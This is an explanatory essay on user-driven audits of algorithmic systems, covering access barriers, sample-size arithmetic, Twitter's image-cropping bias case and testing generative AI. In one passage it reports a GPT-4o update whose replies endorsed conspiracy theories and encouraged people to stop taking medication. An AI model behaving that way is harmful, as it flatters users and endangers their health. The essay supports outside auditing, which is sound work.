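# Access and visibility barriers to user-driven audits of algorithmic systems

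## What users need in order to audit an algorithm

A user-driven audit is an investigation of an algorithmic system, started and directed by people who use the system or are subject to it. An algorithmic system here means any software that ranks, scores, filters or decides, such as a search engine, a review site's filter, a credit model, or a program that estimates which families a child-welfare agency should investigate. Ordinary users have found faults in such systems by noticing an odd result, trying variations and comparing notes with strangers. Some companies changed their products after users published what they found.

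*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) is an early general account of user-driven auditing, based on 15 cases from the news and social media. In one, people discovered that Google Translate turned a Persian message of condolence to people of certain countries, including Lebanon, into congratulations. In another, small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews unless they bought advertising. In all 15, people outside the company could see some of the software's output. This is not true of all software. For example, a tenant whom a landlord rejects because of a screening score may never see the score or even know there was one.

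### Who runs the audit

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the system's owner. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a first-party audit as one carried out by the organisation that built the system, a second-party audit as one carried out by paid contractors, and a third-party audit as one carried out by organisations with no contract with the developer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the hired auditor "external", so an external audit in their sense is not independent. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, treat the user-driven audit as a new kind of third-party audit, much more loosely organised than the work of journalists or academics. Its participants may share no explicit goal, and nobody assigns them tasks.

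A user-driven audit resembles a crowdsourced audit, except that the participants decide what to try next. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers hire many people online, give each a small task and interpret the results themselves. Participants in a user-driven audit can also be experts. Latanya Sweeney, a professor who studies technology and government, searched for her own name on Google and found an advertisement linking it with an arrest record. She later ran a formal study of such advertisements, but Shen and colleagues count the case as a user-driven audit because it began in ordinary use.

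Some specialists would not call a user-driven audit an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the term for examinations in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. User-driven audits normally have neither. The requirement of access matters much more than the terminology, and most of what follows depends on it.

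Audits need users mainly because developers do not know where to look. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing racial and gender bias from an image-captioning program, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to keep a two-week diary of harmful behaviour in the software they used. They received 160 reports of possible bias with evidence attached, on matters from gender and disability to religion and body type. But the researchers also saw some participants search for a term because they expected a biased result, then declare the expectation confirmed on little or no evidence, so a user's report is best treated as a lead that still needs testing.

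Since then, researchers and companies have tried to collect such leads in an organised way. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists tools that help communities run their own audits, "bias bounties" that reward people for reporting bias, and red-teaming, in which participants try to provoke bad behaviour. When the company chooses the target and pays the reward, users no longer direct the work they do.

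### Four phases

Shen and colleagues divide an everyday audit into four phases. During initiation, one or more users notice a harmful or suspicious result, usually while doing something else. Raising awareness means telling other people in a post, a review or a forum thread. During hypothesising and testing, users propose explanations and try inputs that might help distinguish between them. Remediation is whatever change results, whether press coverage, legal action, a fix by the company or a workaround by the users. An audit can return to an earlier phase, skip a phase or stop early.

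Shen and colleagues describe how, from about 2011, business owners in widely separated places noticed that good reviews dropped out of view on Yelp after they had turned down a call from its sales team. When they raised this on Yelp's discussion forum, other users suggested alternative explanations (for example, the filter might hide reviews from people with few friends and no profile picture). Some reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether they would stay visible. Almost 700 lawsuits were filed, but none succeeded, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific evidence.

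Guests who gave a hotel on Booking.com the lowest mark on every item found that the site computed an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Any guest could confirm the skew by trying combinations of marks. But guests could communicate with one another only through the text of their hotel reviews, and the affair got little publicity, while other users who had proved nothing brought lawsuits for years. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1, probably as an indirect result of the guests' discovery.

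Some audits need hardly any testing because a single output is enough to show the fault. Shen and colleagues call this instance-based auditing, and their example is Google Photos, which labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas". Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe another case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, users posted replies that endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Comparison-based auditing is for faults that appear only as a pattern. One arrest-record advertisement beside one Black woman's name could be chance, so Sweeney had to search for many names and compare the results statistically to find out whether it was. Most allegations of bias in credit, housing or policing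 are of this comparative kind, and auditing them requires much more access.

### Availability, testing conditions and awareness

How far an audit gets through the phases depends on three conditions.

Awareness means that people know an algorithm is involved in what happens to them. It differs from the phase of raising awareness, which spreads a suspicion that somebody already has. Without awareness, people cannot initiate an audit. A rejected tenant who thinks the landlord disliked her may complain about the landlord, but she has no reason to ask whether a score was wrong.

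Availability means that an outsider can reach the system and submit an input. People without this access can still notice a bad outcome and publish it, so an audit may get through initiation and raising awareness but stall at testing. It then has only a collection of stories, which may be true but which the system's owner can dismiss.

Testing conditions are the practical circumstances of a test: what it costs, whether the tester can repeat and vary it, whether the tester can see the output, and whether the owner and the law permit it. When these conditions are poor, people still test, but they gather too little evidence to convince anyone, and this may become clear only at remediation, when a company or a court asks for proof. Yelp seems to be an example. Anyone could post a review, but the suspicion was about what happened to a business after it refused to advertise, and no business could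 both refuse and accept at the same time to compare the results.

Users need repeatable outputs to test an algorithm, and newer systems are less likely to provide them. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, notes that outsiders could probe older ranking and recommendation systems because the outputs were repeatable across test inputs. A chatbot that generates text partly at random and adapts to each user's history lacks this repeatability.

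Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee a result. Booking.com's guests knew that the site used a formula, could enter any ratings they liked and could see the output, but they had no place to meet.

These conditions are harder for some people to meet than for others. DeVos and colleagues observe that user-driven audits have so far depended on algorithms that users can see and interact with, and that in many high-stakes settings the people at risk of harm are not users in that sense. In child welfare, or in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, the direct user is a public-sector worker, who operates the system and sees its output. The affected person is the citizen about whom the system decides or advises, and who bears the consequences. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, call screeners see a risk score (a number that a model assigns to predict an event) for families,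 but the families do not see it.

The caseworker and the family each have only part of what an audit needs. Over a year, the caseworker sees enough outputs to notice a pattern, but does not suffer the harm and may not recognise it. The family knows its own circumstances and has strong reason to object, but it sees only one decision and no score. On Twitter or Booking.com, the same person sees many outputs and is affected by them. DeVos and colleagues suggest bringing affected people into audits of systems like the caseworker's, and they point to apps with which gig workers pooled their wage data and exposed inequities that none of them could have seen alone. Dai and colleagues go further and propose a standing channel for reports from a system's whole "affected population", which may include patients, loan applicants or a chatbot user's relatives. Under either proposal, people can still report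 only harms that they connect with the system.

### From free apps to police forecasts

In their study of tweets about four audits, Li and colleagues briefly describe a range of access to algorithms. They put three image tools at the easy end: Twitter's automatic photo cropping; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labelled pictures people uploaded; and Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as paintings. The software was widely available, and people could judge the results by eye. The Apple Card comes next, because testing whether it gave husbands higher credit limits than wives required a person to be married and to apply for the card, which can affect their credit rating. Housing assessment tools, child-welfare prediction and predictive policing are at the far end. The people most affected have no access to these algorithms and sometimes do not know that they exist.

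The Apple Card's algorithm is harder for users to test than Twitter's. A spouse with shared finances is a good comparator because an applicant can use the spouse's result to judge whether their own is unusual. Parents cannot submit test cases to a child-welfare scoring system, however much they are willing to pay or however long they are willing to wait, because they are not its users.

The argument that barriers to access and visibility limit user audits rests on examples, and nobody has measured the effect. Li and colleagues chose their four cases partly for high visibility, and all four took place on Twitter. None was an audit of a housing, child-welfare or policing system. They cite DeVos and colleagues for the claim that affected people lack access to such systems, but DeVos and colleagues make that point while discussing the limits of their own study, in which volunteers largely used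 Google's image search. Shen and colleagues' 15 cases have a similar weakness because they came from a search of news and social media, which finds only audits that drew public attention. Dai and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that problems seldom go viral if they affect a small group or do not fit into an entertaining post.

Ease of testing also does not predict results within the four cases. Li and colleagues count three of them as having led to a significant intervention. The Apple Card is one of the three, but Portrait AI, which users could test freely, is not. The narrower claim that a person who cannot submit inputs cannot run a controlled test still holds, and it does not depend on survey evidence. Measuring how access affects auditing would require a list of systems with known levels of access and a count of the audits of each, including unsuccessful ones.

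### What outsiders can infer

Security researchers use "black-box access" to mean that someone can submit inputs and see outputs, but can't see the code, the weights (the numbers a model has learned) or the data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from grey-box access to part of a system's inner workings and white-box access to all of them. It adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to permission to crash-test a car. In that comparison, having the model's weights would be like being able to examine every component of the car as well.

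The two papers are mostly compatible. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access because it yields evidence about the system in use, whereas the same training data or training procedure can produce many models that behave differently. They acknowledge that black-box access cannot reveal what the developers intended. Casper and colleagues describe further limits. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the choice of inputs affects the result. The tester cannot tell whether a fault lies in the model or in a filter around it. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Both papers focus on professional auditors and ask how much more than black-box access they should get. Users usually have less than black-box access, because it requires choosing the inputs, and someone who has only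 received a decision did not choose any inputs.

How much this costs them is a matter of arithmetic. With black-box access a user can run a paired test, which changes one feature, such as the race of the person shown, and holds the rest fixed. Suppose a program must pick one of two people in a picture, and the two are alike except for race. If race plays no part, each should win half the time, so the fair share p0 is 0.5. Call the share that the white person wins in the long run p1. The number of trials needed is

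n = [(1.96·√(p0(1−p0)) + 0.84·√(p1(1−p1))) / (p1−p0)]²

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, derives the general formula. Over n trials, the observed share varies around the true share p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). To limit false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions, the tester sets the threshold for reporting bias 1.96 standard deviations from p0. To detect a real bias 80% of the time, that threshold must fall 0.84 standard deviations short of p1. The gap between p0 and p1 must cover both distances, and solving for n gives the number of trials required.

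If the white person really wins 70% of the time, 47 trials are enough (52 with a correction that NIST recommends). At 60% the number is 194, and at 55% it is 782. One person can therefore detect a blatant bias in an afternoon, but detecting a slight one takes a crowd or a script. Each trial must use a fresh pair of pictures. Uploading one pair 47 times to a program that always gives the same answer produces a single observation, and Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, call it a category error to treat repeated measures as independent ones. They also explain that the conventional 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detecting a real effect treat a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. Someone about to accuse a company in public might well want a stricter standard.

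People who cannot submit test inputs have to fall back on real outcomes. They can ask whether one group fares worse than another, and for that each group needs

n = 7.85·[p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

where p1 and p2 are now the two groups' true rates. The reasoning is the same, except that both rates are unknown and both samples scatter. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, taken before rounding. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of one group and 20% of another. The bracket is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.37. Multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2.9, and dividing by the square of the ten-point gap, 0.01, gives about 290 people in each group. That makes some 580 applicants who must all be willing to disclose their result, when each of them starts out knowing one. If the rates were 25% and 20%, each group would need about 1,090.

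Even the full sample of 580 would show only whether the gap is due to chance. Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that sample-size calculations assume a representative sample, free of major bias and confounding (another difference between the groups that affects the result). Volunteers who answer a call for stories about refusals are hardly representative. The groups may also differ in ways that matter to the lender. Suppose the lender looks only at income, and refuses 40% of poorer applicants and 10% of richer ones, whatever their group. If two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second are poorer, the overall refusal rates are exactly 30% and 20%.

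A paired test avoids this problem because the tester makes the two cases alike. With real outcomes, adding more people does not solve it; a million applicants would show the same ten-point gap. The gap might still be objectionable. American law sometimes forbids disparate impact, which means worse outcomes for a protected group under a rule that does not mention the group. But an applicant cannot tell whether the lender weighed her race, her income, or something that stands in for both without comparing people whose files are otherwise alike, and the lender has those files.

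## Twitter's image cropping: a feature anyone could test

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, complained on Twitter that Zoom's virtual backgrounds were not working for a Black colleague because the software did not detect the colleague's head. He posted screenshots of their call that showed the two of them side by side. Twitter cropped wide pictures for previews, and the preview showed only Madland. Shen and colleagues recount that he then flipped the picture left to right and posted it again, and the preview still showed Madland.

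Other users began posting test pictures. The best-known came the next day from the programmer Tony Arcieri. He placed Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader of the US Senate, at one end of a very tall image and Barack Obama at the other, with a long white gap between them so that no preview could show both. He also made a version with their positions swapped, and both previews showed McConnell. One theory was that McConnell's red tie explained the result, so Arcieri swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) reports that Obama appeared only when Arcieri inverted the colours of the whole picture. Other users repeated the experiment and got the same result.

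Swapping the two men's positions ruled out the simplest innocent explanation, that the software always kept one end of a picture. But Obama and McConnell differ in much besides race, so the test did not isolate its effect. Some users saw this problem, including one quoted by Li and colleagues who proposed darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's, and added that a smile or glasses might matter. Others tried cartoon characters, dogs and different backgrounds. The German broadcaster DW, for which Höppner was writing, paired the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger, then the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise, and the preview left out the white man both times.

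In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later measured Arcieri's image and found that McConnell's portrait was 936 pixels high and Obama's only 838, another difference that nobody had controlled for. They also ran the image through Google's and Apple's cropping software. Google's would have shown Obama. Apple's placed the point of greatest interest on McConnell's tie, so the tie theory, though wrong about Twitter's software, would have been right about Apple's.

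### How the cropping worked

Twitter had used the software since 2018 to keep the pictures in a timeline to a uniform size. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, describe it from inside the company. It relied on a model that predicts saliency, meaning how strongly people's eyes tend to go to a given part of a picture, and Twitter trained the model on recordings of where people had looked. The model lays a grid of points over the picture and gives each point a score. The program then takes the single highest-scoring point and trims either the height or the width, never both, so that this point stays in the frame. (If the scores on the left and right nearly mirror each other, it crops to the centre instead.)

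When two faces are far apart in a picture, the preview shows only the one with the highest-scoring point, however small the margin, every time anyone uploads that picture. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the item with the maximum value. They add that a few pictures get most of the sharing on a social network, so a tiny difference in score can decide whom a very large audience sees.

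These conditions were close to ideal for an auditor. A test required only an account and some image editing. The cropped preview appeared as soon as the user posted, and the same picture always gave the same crop, so anyone who doubted a result could repeat it. The tests were also public, partly because testers wanted an audience and partly because, until May 2021, they had to publish a picture to see how Twitter would crop it. Each test therefore raised awareness as well as gathering evidence. Twitter did not object, and its chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, tweeted that he welcomed the testing.

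### Ninety-two trials

Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias who later co-wrote the comparison with Google and Apple, ran a more careful test that same weekend. He posted 92 pictures, each pairing a Black face with a white one from the Chicago Faces Database, a public collection of portraits standardised for face position, lighting and expression. Gizmodo (2020) reported that the previews showed the Black face in 52 pictures and the white face in 40, the opposite of what the famous examples suggested.

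Prabhu's 92 trials are too few to refute the claim that the cropping favoured white faces. With a fair share of 50%, the paired-test formula requires 85 trials to detect a true share of 65% reliably (four times out of five) and 98 trials to detect 64%. Ninety-two trials can therefore reliably detect only a split of about 65 to 35 or worse. Prabhu's result could easily be due to chance, since 92 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 52 to 40 about a quarter of the time. The 95% margin of error around his result runs from 33% to 54% for white faces, which includes a substantial bias towards Black faces, no bias, and a slight bias towards white faces.

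In VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*, Prabhu said he was reconsidering a larger experiment because people were citing the 40:52 ratio as proof that the software was not racist. He also doubted that such software could be made unbiased. His fear of misinterpretation was understandable, but only a larger experiment could show how little the small one had established.

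Twitter had made much the same mistake before the software's release. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had tested for racial and gender bias and found no evidence of either. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), posted on 1 October, described the method. For each pair of groups, such as white and Black or male and female, staff joined two faces in random order, recorded which face held the highest point, and repeated this 200 times. By the formula, 200 trials can reliably detect a split of about 60 to 40. If the true share was 54%, a test of that size would have missed the bias about four times in five. The company called its failure to publish the analysis at the time "an oversight". If it had published, any statistically trained reader could have pointed out how small the test was.

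### Twitter's larger study

Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They took pictures of celebrities from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and used its labels for gender and ethnic group to sort them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each group had between 213 and 1,348 pictures. For every pair of groups, they drew one picture at random from each, joined the two side by side, and noted which contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times.

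Yee and colleagues' figures are easy to misread because they define disparate impact as a ratio but report their results as distances from 50%. The ratio is how often the software picks a person from one group divided by how often it picks one from the other, with 1 as parity. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) also uses distances from 50%, reporting a difference of 4% in favour of white people. This means that the software picked the white person 54% of the time and the Black person 46%, a gap of eight points and a ratio of about 0.85. For gender, the distance was 8%, so the software picked the woman 58% of the time and the man 42%.

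A bias of 54 to 46 is real in this dataset, where the margin of error was one point either way, but no individual user could have established it, because the formula requires about 1,220 trials with fresh pairs. The bias is also barely consistent with Prabhu's 92 trials. But the one-point margin applies only to these particular celebrities. In the smallest group, each picture came up about 47 times per comparison, so 10,000 draws provide less information about people in general than the number suggests.

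Prabhu did eventually run the larger experiment. He, Whaley and Birhane built 3,000 images in exactly the format of Arcieri's, 583 pixels by 3,000 with a white block in the middle, and put equal-sized portraits from the Chicago Faces Database at the two ends. They ran 500 images for each pairing of groups. White faces won 1,395 of the 2,000 comparisons between a Black and a white person, or 70%. Where both studies give a figure for the same pairing, the bias is much larger in the tall format:

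| Pairing | White person's share, Yee and colleagues | White person's share, Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White woman and Black woman | 57% | 82% |
| White man and Black man | 52% | 59% |
| White woman and Black man | 63.5% | 90% |

So the users who posted tall pictures in September 2020 happened to use a format in which the bias was severe enough to detect with about 47 new pairs.

It is less clear why the results vary so much. Yee and colleagues suspect that contrast is the cause, because light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of the celebrity pictures. They note that Prabhu's 92 pictures had a plain white background and that the crop favored Black people more often in that test. They also found some support when they scored each picture alone before comparing the scores, since the preference among men switched from white to Black. But they call the explanation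 speculative, and it cannot fully account for the results, because the 3,000 later images also had a white block between the faces and the crop still usually favored white people. Prabhu and colleagues found that small changes to a picture's proportions, lighting or background could transform the results, and they warn that a company could exploit this to produce whatever figure suited it.

The amount of bias measured therefore depends on which pictures are tested. The natural choice would be pictures that people posted on Twitter, but none of these tests of racial bias used a sample of those, so it remains unknown how often the software cropped Black people out in ordinary use.

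### What equal rates leave out

Yee and colleagues argue that even a perfect score on their measure would not have shown that the software was free of representational harm, meaning depictions that reinforce a group's subordination. Whether a crop causes this harm depends on what the picture is about. They give the example of a photograph of a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned person, captioned first as software engineers and then as criminals. Appearing in the preview is an advantage in the first case and a harm in the second. A count of faces would not reveal that a program showed Black people mostly as suspects if it showed Black and white people equally often overall.

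Yee and colleagues make a similar point about women. Users had complained that previews showed women's bodies and cut off their heads. The researchers checked 100 pictures of each gender and found that the crop missed the head in at most three, usually because it had landed on something like the number on a sports shirt. They concluded that the model did not seem to focus on women's bodies. But people who see a woman's head cropped out in their timeline don't know what caused it, and they will interpret the picture in light of a long history of such pictures.

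Yee and colleagues' last objection is to automatic cropping itself. The software is built on the assumption that every picture has a best crop, which a model can predict from eye movements, and it takes the decision away from the person who posted the picture. That person still couldn't choose the crop if the rates were balanced. Choosing the focal point at random, in proportion to the scores, would reduce the bias, but near-identical pictures would then get different crops. They recommended that Twitter drop the model and show the whole picture where possible.

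This seems right about what the rates leave out, but counting is still useful. In October 2020 Twitter was still writing that its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias, and it stopped saying so because its own researchers ran a bigger test.

### Reactions and evidence

So far this account has dwelt on people who ran tests, and they were a minority. Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about four audits: 11,323 about Twitter's cropping, 2,813 about ImageNet Roulette, 1,440 about Portrait AI, and the remaining 2,408 about the Apple Card. They coded 1,800 by hand and trained a classifier, with an accuracy of 88%, to label the whole collection. Each tweet received at most one of five roles. Hypothesising tweets propose why the software behaves as it does. Evidence collection covers test results and testimony. Amplification passes on news articles or draws in other people, and contextualisation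 connects the case with wider technical or social questions (including doubts about the audit itself). Escalation is an emotional reaction, typically short and often rude. The shares for the three image tools were:

| Role | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Evidence collection | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% |
| Amplification | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% |
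| Contextualisation | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Escalation | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% |

More than two-thirds of the tweets about Twitter's cropping only expressed a reaction. The activity was also brief. Thirty per cent of the tweets were posted on one day, Monday 21 September, three days after Madland's post. Of the 10,160 people who took part, 94% tweeted about it only once.

Li and colleagues argue that the individual tweets had an effect together. The reactions showed Twitter that people were angry and pushed the subject into its trending topics, which brought in journalists who could put pressure on the company. The researchers are answering an objection they raise themselves, that the tweets were "slacktivism", meaning activism that takes almost no effort, and were more outrage than testing, so "audit" is too grand a word for them. If they are right, a user-driven audit needs a few people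 who test and many more who draw attention to the results.

The percentages make the objection look stronger than it is. About 1,100 of the 11,323 tweets, or a tenth, gave evidence, and roughly 640 more proposed explanations. One user wrote a program to post images that combined a Black man, a blank panel and a white man. Li and colleagues analysed only the text of the tweets, so some of the reactions may have been captions to test pictures. However, the 1,100 tweets are much weaker evidence than 1,100 trials would be, because many repeated the same few pairs of famous faces and people had more reason to post a striking result than a dull one.

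It is harder to tell how much the crowd influenced Twitter's reply. Li and colleagues concede that descriptive figures like theirs cannot identify causes. The timing is also a problem for them, because Dantley Davis, Twitter's chief design officer, had answered Madland's thread on the Friday with some tests of his own, well before the Monday peak. By the end of the weekend he had tweeted that Twitter should stop cropping pictures. The company evidently didn't need the crowd to notice the problem, though the crowd may well have been needed to turn one executive's opinion into a product change.

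### What Twitter changed

Twitter apologised publicly within days. In its post of 1 October it promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to let people preview how a picture would look. It began testing uncropped pictures in March 2021. In May it began showing pictures in standard proportions in full to all users of its iPhone and Android apps, and published the larger study and the code. The web version followed in November. According to Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021), Twitter still cropped pictures in link previews and in tweets embedded on other sites.

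After Twitter published the code, outsiders could test thousands of pictures without posting any of them and read the scores behind each crop. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, had told Höppner that publishing the code would achieve little because the behaviour of such software also depends on its training data. That is true for explaining a bias, but less so for measuring it.

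Twitter then invited anyone with an account at HackerOne, a site through which companies reward people who report security flaws, to test the cropping software in a contest from 30 July to 6 August, announced in its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, ran the contest with her colleague Jutta Williams. The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led first-ever bug bounty AI bias* (2021), and The Next Web (2021) reported that half went to the winner, Bogdan Kulynych. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Kulynych showed that the software favoured slim, young faces with light or warm-coloured, smooth skin and stereotypically feminine features, and the runners-up found a bias against people with white or grey hair and a preference for English over Arabic script.

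During the September weekend, people compared pairs of faces to ask about race, and nobody seems to have raised hair colour or script. Better access let people ask about other things, but it came late. Twitter had already removed the cropping from its phone apps by August 2021, so the entries could do little for most of the feature's users.

### Portrait AI and ImageNet Roulette

Portrait AI was just as easy to test. The app, apparently made by a single developer, appeared around February 2020 and redrew photographs in the style of eighteenth-century European paintings. From about May 2020, some users noticed that it depicted people of colour as white. The developer apologised in the app's description, explaining that the AI had learned mostly from portraits of Europeans, and promised to fix the problem soon. When Li and colleagues published in 2023, the problem remained, and more than a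 million people had installed the Android version.

Portrait AI has the highest share of evidence among the three image tools and the poorest outcome, though the comparison is weakened because many of the people whose tweets count as evidence were just showing off their portraits. To explain the outcome, Li and colleagues point to a lack of publicity. They found few news articles and no celebrities, and the busiest day in twenty months produced 102 tweets. The kind of fix needed probably mattered too. Twitter could still operate without its cropping, but Portrait AI had nothing to offer without its model, and a better model needed different training pictures.

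By contrast, the makers of ImageNet Roulette wanted people to find fault with it. The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford built it to expose the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that researchers use to train image-recognition software. Visitors to the website could upload a photograph of a face and see how a model trained on those labels would classify it. The model labeled one user a "clown, buffoon, goof" and gave others racist or sexist labels. Paglen and Crawford opened the site to the public in mid-September 2019 and closed it about two weeks later, saying they had made their point. About 600,000 images were eventually removed from ImageNet.

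Here the users discovered little that the makers did not already know. But ordinary people have no reason to query a training dataset, so they would never have come across those labels in daily life. Once Paglen and Crawford gave them access, they generated thousands of examples and brought publicity. Something similar might be possible for other systems that the people affected cannot access, if somebody can obtain the model or the data.

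Access alone does not explain why an audit catches on, because an earlier complaint about Twitter's cropping drew little response when access was the same. In January 2019, twenty months before Madland's post, the news site VentureBeat tweeted an article with a picture of two women and two men, and the preview cut off both women's heads. A user pointed this out, but Shen and colleagues report that only a handful of people joined in, hardly anyone ran a test, and Twitter changed nothing. The people who started the two audits had similar numbers of followers. Shen and colleagues wonder whether the Black Lives Matter protests had made people more alert to race in 2020, or whether the earlier complaint lacked a picture that others could easily imitate, but they don't settle the question.

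When Prabhu and colleagues ran 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events through Twitter's cropping software, 138 of the crops, or 41%, centred on the body, mostly because a sponsor's logo in the background had received the highest score. At that rate, a few dozen such photographs would have exposed the fault. Anyone with a Twitter account could have posted them for free in 2019, but almost nobody did.

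## AI image generators and chatbots: open to all, but hard to test reliably

An AI image generator makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT answers written requests. Both are forms of generative AI, software that composes new text or pictures. No other systems are as easy for outsiders to test, because testing one only requires using it. Users of Twitter's image-cropping software could learn only which part of a picture it would keep, while chatbot users can ask about medicine, history or a cover letter. A paired test requires only a second prompt with one word changed. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this wide availability and range as reasons generative AI has attracted so much attention from user auditors.

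Availability and awareness are therefore rarely a problem here, but reliable testing is difficult because the outputs are much less repeatable than Twitter's crops were.

### Random outputs

Image generators and chatbots produce their results partly at random. Suppose a user asks for 20 pictures of "a doctor" and 16 of them show men. The best estimate of the share of men is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

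1.96·√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.175

or about 18 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%. If 160 of 200 pictures show men, the estimate is still 80% but the margin falls to about 6 points.

Whether 20 pictures are enough depends on the claim. If 16 of 20 pictures of doctors show men, that is good evidence that the generator does not draw men and women equally often, since a generator that did would produce 16 or more men less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the generator exaggerates a real imbalance. If 60% of a country's doctors are men, a generator that matched this share would still produce at least 16 men in 20 pictures about one time in 20. Finding 160 men in 200 pictures would be much stronger evidence, because such a generator would practically never produce that many.

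Randomness helps the tester because each repetition of a prompt provides a fresh observation, as long as they start a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. However, all 200 pictures are evidence about only that one prompt. "A surgeon" or "a doctor talking to a patient" might give quite different results.

### Versions, memory and hidden instructions

Collecting 200 outputs takes time or many helpers, and companies sometimes change their models without announcing it, so the outputs may in effect come from different systems. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its chatbot Claude, allow the company to modify the service at any time without notice. Anyone who tried to reproduce ChatGPT's alarming replies of April 2025 after OpenAI had withdrawn the update would probably have failed, even though the original reports were accurate. Measuring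 the effect of a change is even harder, because it requires outputs from both before and after. To reliably detect a fall in the share of men from 80% to 70%, a user needs about 290 pictures from each period, by the same formula as for the lender's refusals. Few people will have saved that many before a change they didn't expect.

Personalisation causes a similar problem. If a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, two people who type the same question may get different answers because their histories differ. The first half of a paired test may also enter the memory and affect the second half. A user can avoid this by opening a new account or switching memory off, but the test then doesn't cover the personalised service that regular users get.

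Many chatbots also follow instructions that the user cannot see. These are written by the operator, the company that offers the product, which may have built it on another company's model. For the experiments in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) made a shopping assistant by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 a short instruction to recommend products in three to five sentences. If a real shop did this, a customer who got a reckless recommendation could not tell whether the cause was Gemini, the instruction or a missing filter. Operators can also hide restrictions. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reported that Anthropic planned to covertly limit how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help people develop competing AI models, and made the limits visible only after researchers objected. Under the original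 plan, a tester could have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability.

Companies reserve some features for paying subscribers, so people on different plans may be testing different products without realising it. Users who pool results from many plans, dates and accounts can still estimate what users received on average, but they cannot tell which model or setting was responsible for a problem. A company can also reply that it has since replaced the version at fault.

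### Finding faults with WeAudit

Deng and colleagues began with the earlier problem that people often sense something wrong in a picture but cannot explain it. They watched 11 people, ten of whom had never used an image generator, look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, an open-source generator. All 11 struggled to say which part of a picture was harmful and why. The researchers also interviewed seven practitioners who recruited outsiders to test their companies' AI products. The practitioners wanted reports to state what the user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom.

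The researchers then built WeAudit, a website that organises an audit into two loops. In the Investigate loop, users explore prompts, inspect the pictures, reflect on possible harms and report them. In the Deliberate loop, they discuss and verify one another's reports, which can lead to new investigations. The site can show the results of two prompts side by side and keeps a history of earlier prompts. Users who are stuck can open any of 50 worked examples from expert audits, or look up which groups and harms other people have reported most and least. The report form is based on what practitioners asked for, and users also describe in it what a corrected picture would look like.

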